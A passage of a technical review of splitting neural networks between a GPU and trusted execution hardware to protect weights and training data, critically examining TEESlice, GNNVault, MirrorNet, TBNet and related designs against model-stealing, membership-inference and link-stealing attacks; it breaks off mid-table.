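One patient's photograph among 50,000 would rarely change which slices are kept. A firm could remove even this leak by using public pictures to choose the layout, though it would probably need a few extra slices.

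### If the TEE itself leaks

Timing becomes more dangerous when it depends on the features. If the firm's software saves time by skipping multiplications by zero, the gaps between messages would show roughly how many features were zero, which depends on the slice weights. Li and colleagues cite a similar attack that recovered part of a network's weights from a chip that skipped zeros. The TEE should therefore perform the same operations in the same order for every photograph.

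Other side channels can reveal much more. Li and colleagues list attacks that recovered the number of layers, the type of σ function and even the weights. One attack read the exact weights from unencrypted traffic between a processor and its GPU. TEESlice would resist that attack because it never sends its private weights to the GPU and it masks the features. The masks don't protect against an attack that monitors memory use inside the processor.

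Both TEESlice papers suggest combining the system with existing defenses against side channels. One defense uses special processor instructions to block attacks through the cache (the processor's small, fast memory). Another runs a shadow thread beside each protected thread so that the attacker can't share the protected thread's processor core. Full shielding would need the same defenses. TEESlice may be a slightly easier target, since the attacker can see from its messages exactly when each group of slices starts and stops.

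### Why were the copies better than the baseline?

In the stealing tests, surrogates of TEESlice models were on average 1.23 times as accurate as surrogates of fully shielded networks, and 1.32 times as accurate when Li and colleagues extended the test from 12 cases to 20. The same ratios for unprotected networks were 4.28 and 4.57, so TEESlice is far closer to full shielding than to no protection. Some gaps are still large. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 30.87% accuracy against TEESlice and 14.62% against full shielding.

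Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The surrogate did better against TEESlice in 15 of the 20 cases. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the 20 published pairs, the same test that the papers use elsewhere, gives a p-value of about 0.01. (The cases share datasets and a backbone, so they are not fully independent.)

The difference may come from the surrogate's structure. The attacker trained a VGG16 against the fully shielded VGG16, but a ResNet18 with slices against the hybrid that replaced it, and the second surrogate may learn more from so few labels. Private weights on the GPU can't explain the difference, because there were none. In both tests, the attacker started from public weights and trained on a few hundred labels.

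Zhang et al. and Li et al. also tested attackers with different knowledge of the structure. One attacker knew the backbone but not the slices, and another knew the structure of the reference model, an assumption both groups consider unrealistic. The table shows the published surrogate accuracies averaged over the five reference models.

| Dataset | Full shielding | TEESlice, layout known | TEESlice, only backbone known | TEESlice, reference structure known |
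|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.4% | 26.4% | 24.1% | 22.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 10.2% | 17.2% | 12.3% |
| STL10 | 19.3% | 31.3% | 32.7% | 32.3% |
| UTKFace | 46.4% | 49.6% | 51.8% | 50.7% |
| Average | 23.8% | 29.4% | 31.5% | 29.3% |

Attackers who didn't know the layout did slightly better than those who did, which is good evidence that knowing the layout helps an attacker little.

The table also shows that the change of architecture explains only part of the gap, perhaps 10 of the 16 points. An attacker who knew the reference structure trained the same kind of network as the attacker in the full-shielding column, but still averaged 29.3% instead of 23.8%. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, switching the surrogate back to a VGG16 lowered its accuracy from 30.87% to 20.69%.

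The remaining difference may come from the labels. A hybrid is mostly a public network, so its answers could be easier for another public network to imitate than those of a model with every weight retrained. If so, training slices on a public backbone has a weakness that shielding the whole hybrid would not remove.

Differences in how the researchers ran the attacks seem at least as likely. When the reference model is a ResNet18, "only backbone known" and "reference structure known" should be the same attack, because both surrogates are ResNet18s. Yet the published accuracies are 25.63% and 17.33% on CIFAR-10, and 18.33% and 7.78% on CIFAR-100. If nominally identical attacks can differ by 10 points, a 6-point average gap is weak evidence about the protection.

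On another measure, TEESlice did better than full shielding. Zhang and colleagues used each surrogate to make adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool a network, and tried them on the protected model. Over the 20 cases, these fooled TEESlice models 12.0% of the time on average and fully shielded ones 15.4%. TEESlice can't protect a model better than full shielding does, so this gap too must have another cause. The likely cause is architecture, since Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer best between networks of the same design.

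### Attackers with up to 30,000 queries

A fairer comparison would use the same surrogates against both kinds of protection. Zhang and colleagues did this in a separate experiment, with surrogates that included the hybrid structure, the plain backbone and all the reference architectures. Attackers could make from 50 to 30,000 queries, and the maximum equals 60% of the number of training images in CIFAR-100.

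The accuracy curves for TEESlice and full shielding looked alike, and a Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.81. The size of the difference is more informative than the p-value. Surrogates built from the plain backbone were only 0.76% more accurate, in relative terms, against TEESlice than against full shielding. This suggests that most of the 1.23 and 1.32 comes from how the main tests were set up.

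None of these experiments tests an attack on the division. The surrogates are trained on public weights and labels, not on the masked traffic, the timing or the TEE's use of memory, so they would have reached the same accuracy even if the masks were broken. The experiments show that knowing the backbone and the layout gives an attacker little beyond what the labels give. The evidence about the traffic comes from the simulation argument.

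### Why 50% says little about membership

Membership inference against TEESlice was right exactly 50.00% of the time in all 20 cases, no better than guessing. Against full shielding, its accuracy was between 49.91% and 50.08%. The results match only because the attack failed in both settings.

The attack examines the surrogate instead of the protected model. The surrogate was trained on only a few labels, so it had learned almost nothing about individual training pictures. Zhang and colleagues explain that a surrogate that was never trained on the protected model's training data behaves the same way on members and non-members of that data. On a test of 30,000 records, random guesses would typically miss 50% by about 0.3 points, so a result of exactly 50% probably means the attack gave every record the same answer.

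Much simpler attacks do better. An attacker who knows the correct label for a record can submit it and guess "member" if the model gets it right. According to *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), this gap attack sets a minimum for what any attacker with labels can achieve. When half the records are members, its accuracy is

(training accuracy + 100% − test accuracy) / 2

The fully trained networks in the membership tests were heavily overfitted. They classified about 100% of their training pictures correctly but only 48–93% of the test pictures. ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 scored 99.99% and 61.69%, so the gap attack would be right 69% of the time.

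With full shielding and one query per record, the same formula gives an average of 60% over all 20 reference models. The published attack averaged about 68% on unprotected networks. For ResNet34 on CIFAR-100, the gap attack would beat the published attack, with 68.5% against 65.56%. Full shielding therefore protects the training data much less than the benchmark suggests.

Better attacks alter a picture and measure how easily the model's label changes. A network often keeps its label for a training picture under changes that would flip its label for a new one. The attacker can shift or rotate the picture slightly and count how often the label stays the same. A boundary attack searches for the smallest change that flips the label. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* found that the boundary attack did at least as well as attacks that see confidence scores, and that combining it with shifts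 and rotations did better than either alone.

*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) introduced the surrogate attack that the TEESlice benchmark used. It also proposed a boundary attack, which the benchmark did not use and which in some cases beat attacks based on scores. A strict query limit weakens the surrogate attack more than the boundary attack.

*Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (Xu, 2023) found that earlier boundary attacks missed the shortest route to a different label for more than half the pictures. Checking the routes to all the other labels fixed this for almost every picture and improved the attack's results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

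*OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks usually need many queries and struggle to identify members without many false positives, and it proposes a one-shot alternative. The attacker also needs the photograph in question, but someone who has a former patient's photograph and diagnosis could run the gap attack with a single query.

All this applies equally to a fully shielded camera, so it doesn't contradict the security argument. A hybrid might leak less than its reference model, because training changes far fewer of its weights and it may memorize fewer pictures. Comparing the hybrids' training and test accuracies would be an easy first check.

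### Learning the slice from the answers

The more practical worry is that an attacker could steal the model by querying it. TEESlice gives them the backbone, so they only have to learn what the slices contribute.

Before TEESlice, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) studied this situation in language models in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, where the attacker and the victim both start from a public model such as BERT. They found that the attacker could copy models for several tasks without real training data, using random sequences of words with a few adjustments for each task.

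Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, replaced much of the training with algebra. They studied a public network followed by a single private layer. If the public part is frozen, the attacker can compute the features φ(x) that enter the private layer for any input x. Suppose the model also returns the probability pᵢ of each class i. Then for any two classes,

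log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·φ(x) + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

where w and b are the private layer's weights. The left side is the model's answer and φ(x) comes from the public network, so each query gives one linear equation. With 768 features, a common size, there are 769 unknowns for each pair of classes, and the same 769 queries serve every pair. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that a small number of ordinary inputs was enough for a close copy, which makes the attack indistinguishable from legitimate use.

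This is a serious problem for the simplest design, a frozen network with one private layer at the end. TEESlice is harder to attack this way, so the thief has to train a copy instead. A label reveals only which score is highest, which gives the thief an inequality instead of an equation. The slices also sit in the middle of the network with σ functions after them, so their weights don't appear in any simple linear equation.

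In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) tested how well that can work against vision transformers, a newer type of image network, fitted with LoRA adapters (pairs of small matrices trained alongside the frozen layers). The attacker knew the class names but had no suitable photographs, so a language model wrote descriptions of each class and an image generator turned them into pictures. The attacker then trained new adapters on the victim model's answers to 10,000 queries.

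In one version of the attack, the attacker trained a first copy using the class names as labels, then queried the model on pictures where the copy was unsure or disagreed with the class name. The table shows the better of the two versions in each case.

| Dataset | Victim's accuracy | Copy, same backbone | Copy, different backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUBS200) | 88.09% | 75.35% | 50.14% |
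| Objects (Caltech256) | 94.47% | 89.30% | 65.01% |
| Indoor scenes (Indoor67) | 85.52% | 82.61% | 65.07% |
| Food (Food101) | 91.07% | 80.57% | 44.53% |
| Flowers (Flowers102) | 98.66% | 93.74% | 61.16% |

The best success rate, measured as the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's, was 96.60%, for indoor scenes. That attacker used the same backbone as the victim, although the paper's abstract reports the figure for attacks that use a different one. The best result with a different backbone was 76.09%.

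In *StolenLoRA*, attackers did 17 to 36 points better with the victim's backbone than with a different one. TEESlice exposes the backbone on the GPU, where anyone can read it, while full shielding could hide which public network the firm started from. The TEESlice benchmark doesn't count this as a disadvantage, since its attacker can identify the right public network even under full shielding. *StolenLoRA* may exaggerate the benefit of having the victim's backbone, however, because the alternative was pretrained on a smaller dataset by a different method and may have been a worse starting point for any task.

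Most of these results also assume that the victim returns probabilities. When it returned only labels, the simpler version's accuracy on birds fell from 75.35% to 67.00%, still about three-quarters of the victim's accuracy.

It is less clear that small adapters make a model easier to steal, as Wang and colleagues suggest. All the models they attacked used LoRA, so the experiments don't show whether a fully fine-tuned network would have been harder to copy.

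The number of queries far exceeds what TEESlice's threat model allows. Indoor67 has 5,360 training pictures, so a limit of 1% of that number would allow 53 queries, fewer than one per class. But a ResNet18 hybrid classifies about 58 pictures per second, so with enough masks it could answer 10,000 queries in three minutes.

### Defenses the firm has to add

Zhang and colleagues accept that query attacks still work against TEESlice. They treat defenses against these attacks as a separate matter, which is fair, since a fully shielded model would need the same defenses. They also argue that the attacks are much less effective because the attacker lacks the architecture and the weights. That argument is weaker, because the attacker they assume by default knows the architecture and already has most of the weights.

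Li and colleagues list three kinds of defense: returning only labels, distorting the outputs, and looking for suspicious queries. TEESlice already returns only labels. Detecting suspicious queries is difficult if an attacker can use ordinary pictures. Krishna and colleagues tested two defenses, detecting unnatural queries and planting a watermark in the answers, and found that both stopped only naive attackers.

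Wang and colleagues tried a defense suited to small private components. The firm trains two adapters that are both accurate but differ as much as possible in their outputs, then answers each query with one picked at random. On birds, this cut an older attack, KnockoffNets, from 70.90% to 20.78%, but the version of StolenLoRA that chooses its queries lost only about 10 points. Random switching would also be awkward in a medical device, because the same mole could be labeled "suspicious" on one try and "harmless" on the next.

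The remaining option is to limit the number of queries, which the threat model already assumes. But the limit also applies to honest users. A clinic that photographs 500 moles a day would use up the camera's total allowance of under 500 pictures on the first day. In 20 days it would make 10,000 queries, as many as *StolenLoRA* used, and its real photographs of skin would be better training material than generated ones. The firm could instead set a higher limit per day or month, but that would only slow a patient thief down.

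Masks are a convenient way to enforce such a limit. Every photograph uses up a set of masks, so if the firm supplies them, it knows how many photographs each camera can classify. It could refuse to send more when a camera's use looks out of proportion to the clinic's size.

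## What changes when data flows only into the secure hardware?

TEESlice needs one-time masks because its slices send their results back to the GPU. A one-way design removes this return path. The exposed network runs entirely on the GPU and copies its features into the TEE, where a small private branch uses them to predict a label, the only output that leaves the TEE.

Sending data only into the TEE would make the camera much simpler. If the exposed network is a public backbone, a thief can compute every feature that enters the TEE, so the features don't need masking. The σ functions can run on the GPU in ordinary arithmetic, without rounding, and the camera no longer has to prepare and store anything for masking. eNNclave has the simplest one-way design, in which the final layers are private. Newer systems run private layers alongside the exposed ones.

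### What the private branch can no longer do

In TEESlice, a slice changes the input to the next frozen layer. In a one-way design, the two calculations stay apart:

- exposed: x₃ = L₃(x₂)
- shielded: s₃ = B₃(s₂, x₃)

Here L₃ is the frozen layer, B₃ is a small private layer, and s₂ and s₃ are private features. The private branch can correct the backbone's features, but the backbone never processes the corrected versions, so any further computation on them has to happen in the slow TEE.

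Results from *Gecko*, the design with an encrypted private part, suggest that extra features from inside a frozen network don't always help. For medical images, its private part receives features from 44 points in the network. It scored 78.75% on a set of skin images in seven classes, the same as a classifier trained on the backbone's last layer alone. Neither model was fully fine-tuned, so the result doesn't show how much freezing the backbone reduces accuracy.

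The extra features are also meant to make the private part harder to copy. An attacker who sees the same features the private part receives has to learn only the step from those features to the answer, a risk that *Gecko* calls a feature-space shortcut. In its tests with 200 to 5,000 queries, a design that exposed only last-layer features was much easier to copy than one that exposed the same number of features from many layers. Against the many-layer design, an attacker who reused the exposed features reached 55.81% accuracy after 6,400 queries, while one who ignored them and fine-tuned a whole network reached 85.71%.

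That comparison might look different with more queries. The private part in this test was a single linear layer that took about 104,000 inputs and returned probabilities. An attacker using the algebra from Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues should be able to recover the layer almost completely with roughly 104,000 suitable queries. Returning only labels prevents this attack, while exposing more features only makes it harder.

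One-way designs also lose TEESlice's check on the GPU, because Freivalds' test covers only multiplication by known weights and here the GPU applies the σ functions too. Li and colleagues make the same point about designs that split a network at a single place. Without the check, a thief could send features to the TEE that no photograph would produce. *Gecko* excludes such queries by assumption, but the camera's threat model includes them. The TEE could catch some of them by occasionally running the whole backbone itself.

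### Hiding the links in a graph

*Graph in the Vault* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents GNNVault, which applies the one-way idea to graph neural networks. These networks classify each item partly by using data about the items linked to it. Suppose a shop's app recommends products. Each product's price, category and reviews are public, but the links between products come from years of customer behavior. The network needs these links whenever it runs, so the shop has to put them on the customer's device along with the weights.

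A layer of the network computes

H′ = σ(ÂHW)

Each row of H holds one item's current features, and W holds the weights. Â is a table of links, scaled so that items with many links don't dominate. Multiplying by Â mixes each item's features with those of its neighbors, and multiplying by W then works as in any other network.

Ding and colleagues couldn't download a backbone, because graph networks depend too heavily on the particular dataset. They train one in four steps:

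1. They build a substitute graph by linking each item to the two items with the most similar public features.
2. They train the backbone to classify items using this substitute graph.
3. They freeze the backbone and train a small private network, the rectifier, which takes the backbone's features and uses the real links.
4. They put the backbone and the substitute graph outside the TEE, and the rectifier and the real links inside it.

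In the shop, the substitute graph might link a tent to another tent, while the real graph might link the tent to insect spray because customers buy the two together. The rectifier has to correct for the difference.

Ding and colleagues tried three ways of wiring the rectifier to the backbone. In the parallel wiring, each rectifier layer receives the output of the matching backbone layer along with the previous rectifier layer's output. In the cascaded wiring, the backbone finishes first, and the rectifier then receives the outputs of all the backbone layers joined together. In the series wiring, the rectifier receives only the final backbone layer's output.

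The table shows the percentage of items each model classified correctly. The original is an unprotected network with the backbone's architecture and the real links.

| Dataset | Original | Backbone alone | Parallel | Cascaded | Series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.4 | 60.2 | 78.8 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| Citeseer | 65.2 | 60.3 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 68.7 |
| Pubmed | 77.1 | 66.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 | 75.1 |
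| Computer | 75.5 | 56.6 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 78.2 |
| Photo | 83.7 | 68.3 | 84.9 | 85.1 | 84.2 |
| CoraFull | 59.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 55.8 | 58.0 |

On Cora, a set of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, the parallel rectifier recovers most of the lost accuracy with about 22,000 weights inside the secure hardware, compared with 188,000 outside it. The series rectifier does almost as well with only 9,000. The claimed accuracy loss of less than 2% holds for the parallel rectifier on all six datasets, but the cascaded rectifier loses up to 3.7 points.

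On three datasets, every rectifier beats the original. Perhaps the combined model benefits from using both similarity and real links. But training used only 20 labeled items per class, and the table gives a single accuracy for each model, so differences of a point or two may not mean much.

The backbone greatly reduces the number of weights that need shielding because its first layer is so large. On Cora, that layer reduces 1,433 features per paper to 128, which takes about 183,000 of the backbone's 188,000 weights. However, the substitute graph has to be reasonable. With random links, the backbone scored 17.2% and the rectifier raised this only to 51.5%. With a backbone that used no links at all, the rectifier reached 76.8%.

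### Did the exposed backbone see anything private?

GNNVault's backbone never sees the real links, but it does train on the task's labels. Ding and colleagues treat its training data as public. The backbone's weights are exposed, so a thief can take a working classifier with 60.2% accuracy on Cora. If the labels are valuable, the thief gains some of that value. This guarantee is weaker than TEESlice's, because everything TEESlice puts on the GPU was already available to download.

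Ding and colleagues used link stealing to test whether the links leak. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines this attack as working out whether two given items in the training graph are linked. Graph layers make linked items' features more alike, so the attacker measures how similar two items' features are and guesses that similar pairs are linked.

The score is the chance that a randomly chosen linked pair looks more similar than an unlinked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With cosine similarity on Cora, the attack scored 0.972 against the unprotected network, 0.765 against GNNVault's exposed features, and 0.754 against a network that used no links. So most of what the attacker could still guess comes from public features, since similar papers tend to cite each other.

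GNNVault scored slightly above the no-links baseline in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The real links can't explain this gain because they weren't used to train the backbone. More likely, the substitute graph makes similar items look even more alike.

For the same reason, the test could hardly have failed. It examined only the exposed features, but the labels the TEE outputs depend on the real links. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) found that returning only labels did not stop its attacks. Those attacks targeted networks that can classify items added after training, so the finding may not apply to GNNVault's fixed graphs. But GNNVault also relies on returning only labels, and Ding and colleagues did not attack the labels.

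A thief who tampers with the data could probably do much more than one who only watches. In the parallel wiring, the last rectifier layer mixes each paper's features with those of its direct neighbors. If the thief replaces one paper's features with extreme values just before they enter that layer, only the labels of that paper and the papers linked to it can change. Repeating this for all 2,708 papers could reveal much of the citation graph. Ding and colleagues exclude this attack by assuming that the attacker does not tamper, which is optimistic because the attacker owns the device.

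### GNNVault on real hardware

Ding and colleagues ran GNNVault on a desktop with an Intel Core i7-7700 and SGX. The series wiring took 52% to 131% longer than an unprotected network on the same processor. The other two wirings were slower because they move more features into the enclave. A GPU would speed up the backbone but not the transfers or the rectifier.

The rectifiers used at most 41.6 MB of the 96 MB of secure memory available. Ding and colleagues say a complete network would not fit, because the backbones used more than 128 MB. That comparison probably exaggerates the problem, since the backbone ran in PyTorch, a large general-purpose library, while the rectifier was a compact C++ program. Cora's features take about 16 MB and the backbone's weights less than 1 MB, so a C++ version of the whole network might well fit. CoraFull gives a stronger reason to divide the network, because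 its features would take about 690 MB if stored in full.

### Leaving the exposed part deliberately inaccurate

Two earlier one-way designs train the exposed part on private data and rely on that part being too inaccurate to be worth stealing. *MirrorNet* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) puts a full-sized network in the normal world and a miniature copy, with only one to four channels per layer, in the TEE. After each exposed layer, the device sends a few channels of that layer's output into the TEE, which adds them to the miniature network's features. At the end, the TEE adds the two networks' scores and releases a label.

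Joint training starts both networks from random weights and rewards only the accuracy of their combined answer. The exposed network becomes inaccurate on its own, even without a direct penalty for accuracy, because its scores only have to be right after the TEE corrects them.

*TBNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) starts from a working model. The exposed branch begins as a copy of that model, and a second branch with the same architecture goes in the TEE. Joint training transfers part of what the exposed branch has learned to the TEE branch. The method then removes the least important channels from both branches, about 10% at a time, and retrains after each cut. Finally, it restores the exposed branch to its state before the last cut, so that its layout no longer matches that of the TEE branch.

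The table compares each complete model with its exposed part used alone. The MirrorNet results are for the four-channel version.

| Design | Network and dataset | Complete model | Exposed part alone | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorNet | VGG-7, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 73.3% | 18.6 |
| MirrorNet | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 86.1% | 8.6 |
| TBNet | VGG18, CIFAR-10 | 90.72% | 69.80% | 20.92 |
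| TBNet | VGG18, CIFAR-100 | 68.37% | 42.64% | 25.73 |
| TBNet | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.68% | 10.00% | 81.68 |

MirrorNet's abstract reports an 18.6-point gap, but the gap is smaller for larger networks. With a single channel in the TEE, it is only 0.2 points for VGG-7. TBNet's ResNet20 result is no better than guessing among ten classes, partly because its exposed branch omits the shortcuts that let data skip layers in a ResNet.

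MirrorNet adds very little running time. On a Raspberry Pi 3, protecting VGG-7 raised the time per picture by 0.99%, from 717 to 724 ms. TBNet saves less because its TEE has to run a substantial network of its own. Compared with shielding the whole model, it cut VGG18's time from 2.40 to 1.96 seconds and its secure memory by a factor of up to 2.45.

### Could retraining close the gap?

The gap measures what a thief gets by copying the exposed part and running it unchanged. A thief could get more by collecting some labels and retraining the copy first. Liu, Luo and colleagues used this attack against designs that hide only the last layer. They replaced the last layer of a small network, LeNet-5, with a random one. Retraining on 1% of the dataset restored the original accuracy within 20 passes through the data.

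The MirrorNet paper argues that a thief would have to retrain the exposed network from scratch, but it doesn't report trying the same attack on that network. The argument seems doubtful. A 3 × 3 convolution from four channels to four has only 144 weights, so the miniature network can't contribute much to recognizing pictures. Most of the useful features must come from the exposed layers. A thief could probably keep those and train new final layers, as with LeNet-5.

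To test TBNet against retraining, Liu, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the exposed VGG18 branch on between 1% and 100% of the training data. With all of CIFAR-100's training images, the branch reached 65.59% accuracy, against 68.37% for the complete model. They present this as a success because the attacker still falls short, but retraining closed about nine-tenths of the original gap. An attacker with all the training data hardly needs stolen weights, though. They did not test an attacker who has the same few labels but starts from an ordinary public network. That comparison would show whether the exposed branch leaks information by giving the attacker a better start.

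Li and colleagues list partial leakage from the backbone as a limitation of MirrorNet, and Mao and colleagues raise the same concern about both designs. Neither group attacked either design. The benchmark of partition after training gives good reason for concern, though, because access to fine-tuned layers made its surrogates so accurate. Inaccurate answers from the backbone are also weak evidence of privacy, because the exposed weights were trained on the training pictures. Neither the MirrorNet nor the TBNet experiments include membership inference.

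TBNet's results also suggest a simpler option for firms that can accept slightly lower accuracy. They could ship only the small secure branch, inside the TEE, and expose nothing. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues retrained that branch alone, it scored 87.57% with VGG18 and 89.41% with ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, which is 3.2 and 2.3 points below the complete TBNet models. (The paper reports slightly larger drops, apparently measured from the original models.)

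### Protecting the user's picture instead

*All Rivers Run to the Sea* (Niu, Ali and colleagues, 2024) describes Delta, a system that uses a similar split to protect a user's data from a cloud provider rather than to hide the model's weights. A private environment runs the first layer and separates its features into two parts. A small private model processes the part that holds most of the information, and a large model on the GPU processes the rest. The private environment then adds the two models' scores together.

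Delta sends some data out of the private environment, so it adds random noise to that data and reduces each number to a single bit. Unlike a one-time mask, the noise stays in the calculation. It provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what the provider sees. Adding noise only to the less important part of the data limits the loss of accuracy. At one privacy setting, ResNet-18 scored 92.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.6% when Niu and colleagues added noise to all the features.

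Delta took 20 ms to process a batch of 32 CIFAR-100 images, compared with 510 ms in SGX alone and 84 ms with Slalom. *SpliTEE* (2026) makes a similar tradeoff between noise and accuracy to protect users' prompts to language models.

### Two questions for every design

A firm comparing these designs should ask what the exposed part learned from and what leaves the TEE. The table doesn't count the final answer, which every design has to give the user. Only eNNclave has a plain "no" in both columns, but freezing its early layers made it less accurate.

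| Design | Did the exposed part ever see private data? | Does anything derived from secrets leave the TEE? |
|---|---|---|
| eNNclave | No | No |
| TEESlice | No | Yes, features under one-time masks |
| GNNVault | Not the links, but it trained on the task's labels | No |
| MirrorNet | Yes, it trained together with the shielded part | No |
| TBNet | Yes, it began as a copy of the finished model | No |
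| Delta | Yes, in noisy form | Yes, noisy one-bit features of the user's data |

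## Does the approach work for transformers and large language models?

Small private adapters perform nearly as well as ordinary fine-tuning on transformers, the type of network behind language models. Running them safely is harder because TEESlice's masks don't work on attention, an operation that transformers use and ResNet18 doesn't. Li and colleagues propose a replacement for the masks but report no test of it.

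Suppose the camera firm also wants its device to draft a referral letter after each examination. The firm downloads a public language model and trains it on letters that doctors wrote about their patients. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. A vision transformer does the same with square patches of a picture. The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention module passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward module processes each token separately.

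### LoRA adapters as slices

Li and colleagues use LoRA adapters as the private slices. Next to a frozen layer with weights W, the firm trains two narrow tables, A and B, so that the layer computes

Wx + B(Ax)

A reduces the input to a few numbers, and B expands them back to full size. With 768 features and a reduced size, or rank, of 4, A and B together have 6,144 weights, while W has 589,824. The private part is therefore small from the start of training.

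Each transformer block has six layers that can take an adapter, four in the attention module and two in the feed-forward module. Li and colleagues say that importance numbers are hard to train in such complex networks, so they rank each adapter by the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The rest of the pruning works as it does for image networks.

This ranking is crude because doubling every weight in A and halving every weight in B usually changes the sum but leaves the adapter's output unchanged. As with the other slices, though, a poor ranking doesn't affect secrecy.

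### Why masks fail on attention

The attention module computes three lists for each token, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies a token's query by every token's key to get scores. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the module uses these shares to average the values. In the letter, the module can use this average to give "it" information from "mole" several words earlier.

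Masks work on the layers that produce the queries, keys and values, because those layers multiply features by fixed weights. Attention then multiplies features by other features. If the TEE masks a query q with r and a key k with s, the GPU returns

(q + r)(k + s) = qk + qs + rk + rs

The trusted execution environment (TEE) needs to obtain qk. It can compute rs in advance, but qs and rk depend on the input, so it has to compute them after the input arrives.

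Suppose q = 3 and k = 5, with masks of 10 and 20. The GPU receives 13 and 25 and returns 325. Subtracting the prepared 10 × 20 = 200 leaves 125. To get 15, the TEE must compute 3 × 20 = 60 and 10 × 5 = 50 and subtract both. Those two multiplications are more work than computing 3 × 5 directly. Averaging the values has the same problem, since the shares also depend on the input.

The simplest solution is to compute these products in the TEE. In a block of standard proportions, with n tokens of d features each, they take about n/(6d) as much arithmetic as the block's linear layers. That is about 4% for a vision transformer with 197 tokens and 768 features. With 4,608 tokens, the same model would need as much arithmetic for the products as for all its linear layers. Text generators need about half as much for the products, because each token attends only to earlier ones. A TEE can therefore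 handle short inputs but would be slow on long documents.

Transformers also need more traffic between the TEE and the GPU. If the TEE handles attention and the σ functions, each block needs four exchanges with the GPU, so a 12-block network needs 48, compared with about 17 for ResNet18. A text generator repeats all 48 for every new token, so generating 100 tokens would take 4,800 exchanges. Each exchange also uses up masks, which are slow to prepare for a large language model.

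### Replacing attention

Li and colleagues propose to replace some of the attention modules with "linear attention", which multiplies features only by weights. It joins the query and the key into one list, multiplies that by a table of weights and applies softmax. It then joins the result to the value and multiplies by weights again. The TEE can mask both multiplications in the usual way. (Elsewhere, the name usually refers to a faster form of attention that still multiplies features together, which would not solve this problem.)

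Replacing every module would greatly reduce performance, so Li and colleagues let training decide where to do it. Each layer computes a mixture,

output = β × attention + (1 − β) × linear attention

and training adjusts β. The loss adds the β values of all the layers to the usual penalty for errors, which pushes the model towards linear attention wherever that costs little accuracy. After training, the firm replaces attention completely in the layers where β is small. Presumably the TEE has to compute it in the others.

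The published formulas don't give the sizes of the weight tables, so it is unclear how well the substitute can work. If the first table gives each pair of tokens a single score, that score is the sum of one part from the query and one part from the key. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output of softmax, so the query's part would cancel and every token would draw information from the same places. For example, "it" could not draw mainly from "mole" while another word drew mainly from the patient's name. A larger table could avoid this.

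The substitute may also compromise secrecy. The new tables are not in the network that the firm downloaded, and the firm trains them on its own task. If the training data is the patients' letters, sending the tables to the GPU exposes weights trained on private data, which would break TEESlice's central guarantee. Masks can't prevent this because they hide features, not weights.

The firm could fix this by training the linear attention on public text and freezing it before any training on the letters. The backbone would then differ from the download but contain nothing private. Keeping the new tables in the TEE would also be safe, though it would lose much of the benefit. In *CryptPEFT*, a one-way design for encrypted computation, Xia, Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by putting a simplified attention module inside the private adapter and leaving the backbone unchanged. Li and colleagues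 don't discuss the issue, and they report no accuracy figures for linear attention or values of β in their transformer experiments.

### Tests on vision transformers

Li and colleagues tested the adapters on four vision transformers. The two Base networks have 12 blocks and 768 features per token, and the two Large ones have 24 blocks and 1,024 features. The number in each network's name is its patch width in pixels. They initially placed rank-4 adapters only beside the query and value layers, which gave 24 adapters in each Base network and 48 in each Large one.

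The published table has its columns the wrong way round. Its heading puts the reference model first, which would mean the hybrids were usually more accurate and ran 100% of their computation in the TEE. The accompanying text says the opposite on both points. The table below corrects the order, giving the reference model's accuracy first and then the hybrid's.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | Adapters' share of computation |
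|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base/16 | 97.85% → 97.69% | 89.40% → 89.03% | 99.35% → 99.35% | 0.077–0.096% |
| ViT-Base/32 | 98.39% → 98.30% | 90.72% → 90.31% | 99.15% → 99.26% | 0.105–0.112% |
| ViT-Large/16 | 98.92% → 98.64% | 92.83% → 92.16% | 99.70% → 99.67% | 0.072–0.102% |
| ViT-Large/32 | 98.85% → 98.73% | 92.28% → 91.50% | 99.58% → 99.57% | 0.077–0.090% |

The hybrids lost 0.23 points on average and never more than 0.78. They did much better on CIFAR-100 than the ResNet18 hybrid, which lost 3.15 points. A stronger backbone probably explains some of the difference. The reference models may explain some too, because Li and colleagues don't say how they trained them. If a reference was the same network with all its adapters in place, the comparison measures only the loss from pruning.

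The average shielded share of 0.089% is also too favorable, because it counts only the adapters. Computing the attention products in the TEE as well would add roughly 1–4% of the network's computation for the usual 224 × 224-pixel images, which is still small but about 10 to 50 times the adapters' work. Li and colleagues didn't time the vision transformers on secure hardware, and the ResNet18 results showed that transfers and σ functions can take longer than the slices.

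### Why the BART test says little

The other experiment tested model stealing against BART, a language model with a few hundred million weights, on three classification tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies whether a film review is positive; in MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same thing; and in RTE, whether one sentence follows from another. The last row of the table gives the score for always guessing the most common answer in each task's standard validation set.

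| | SST-2 | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
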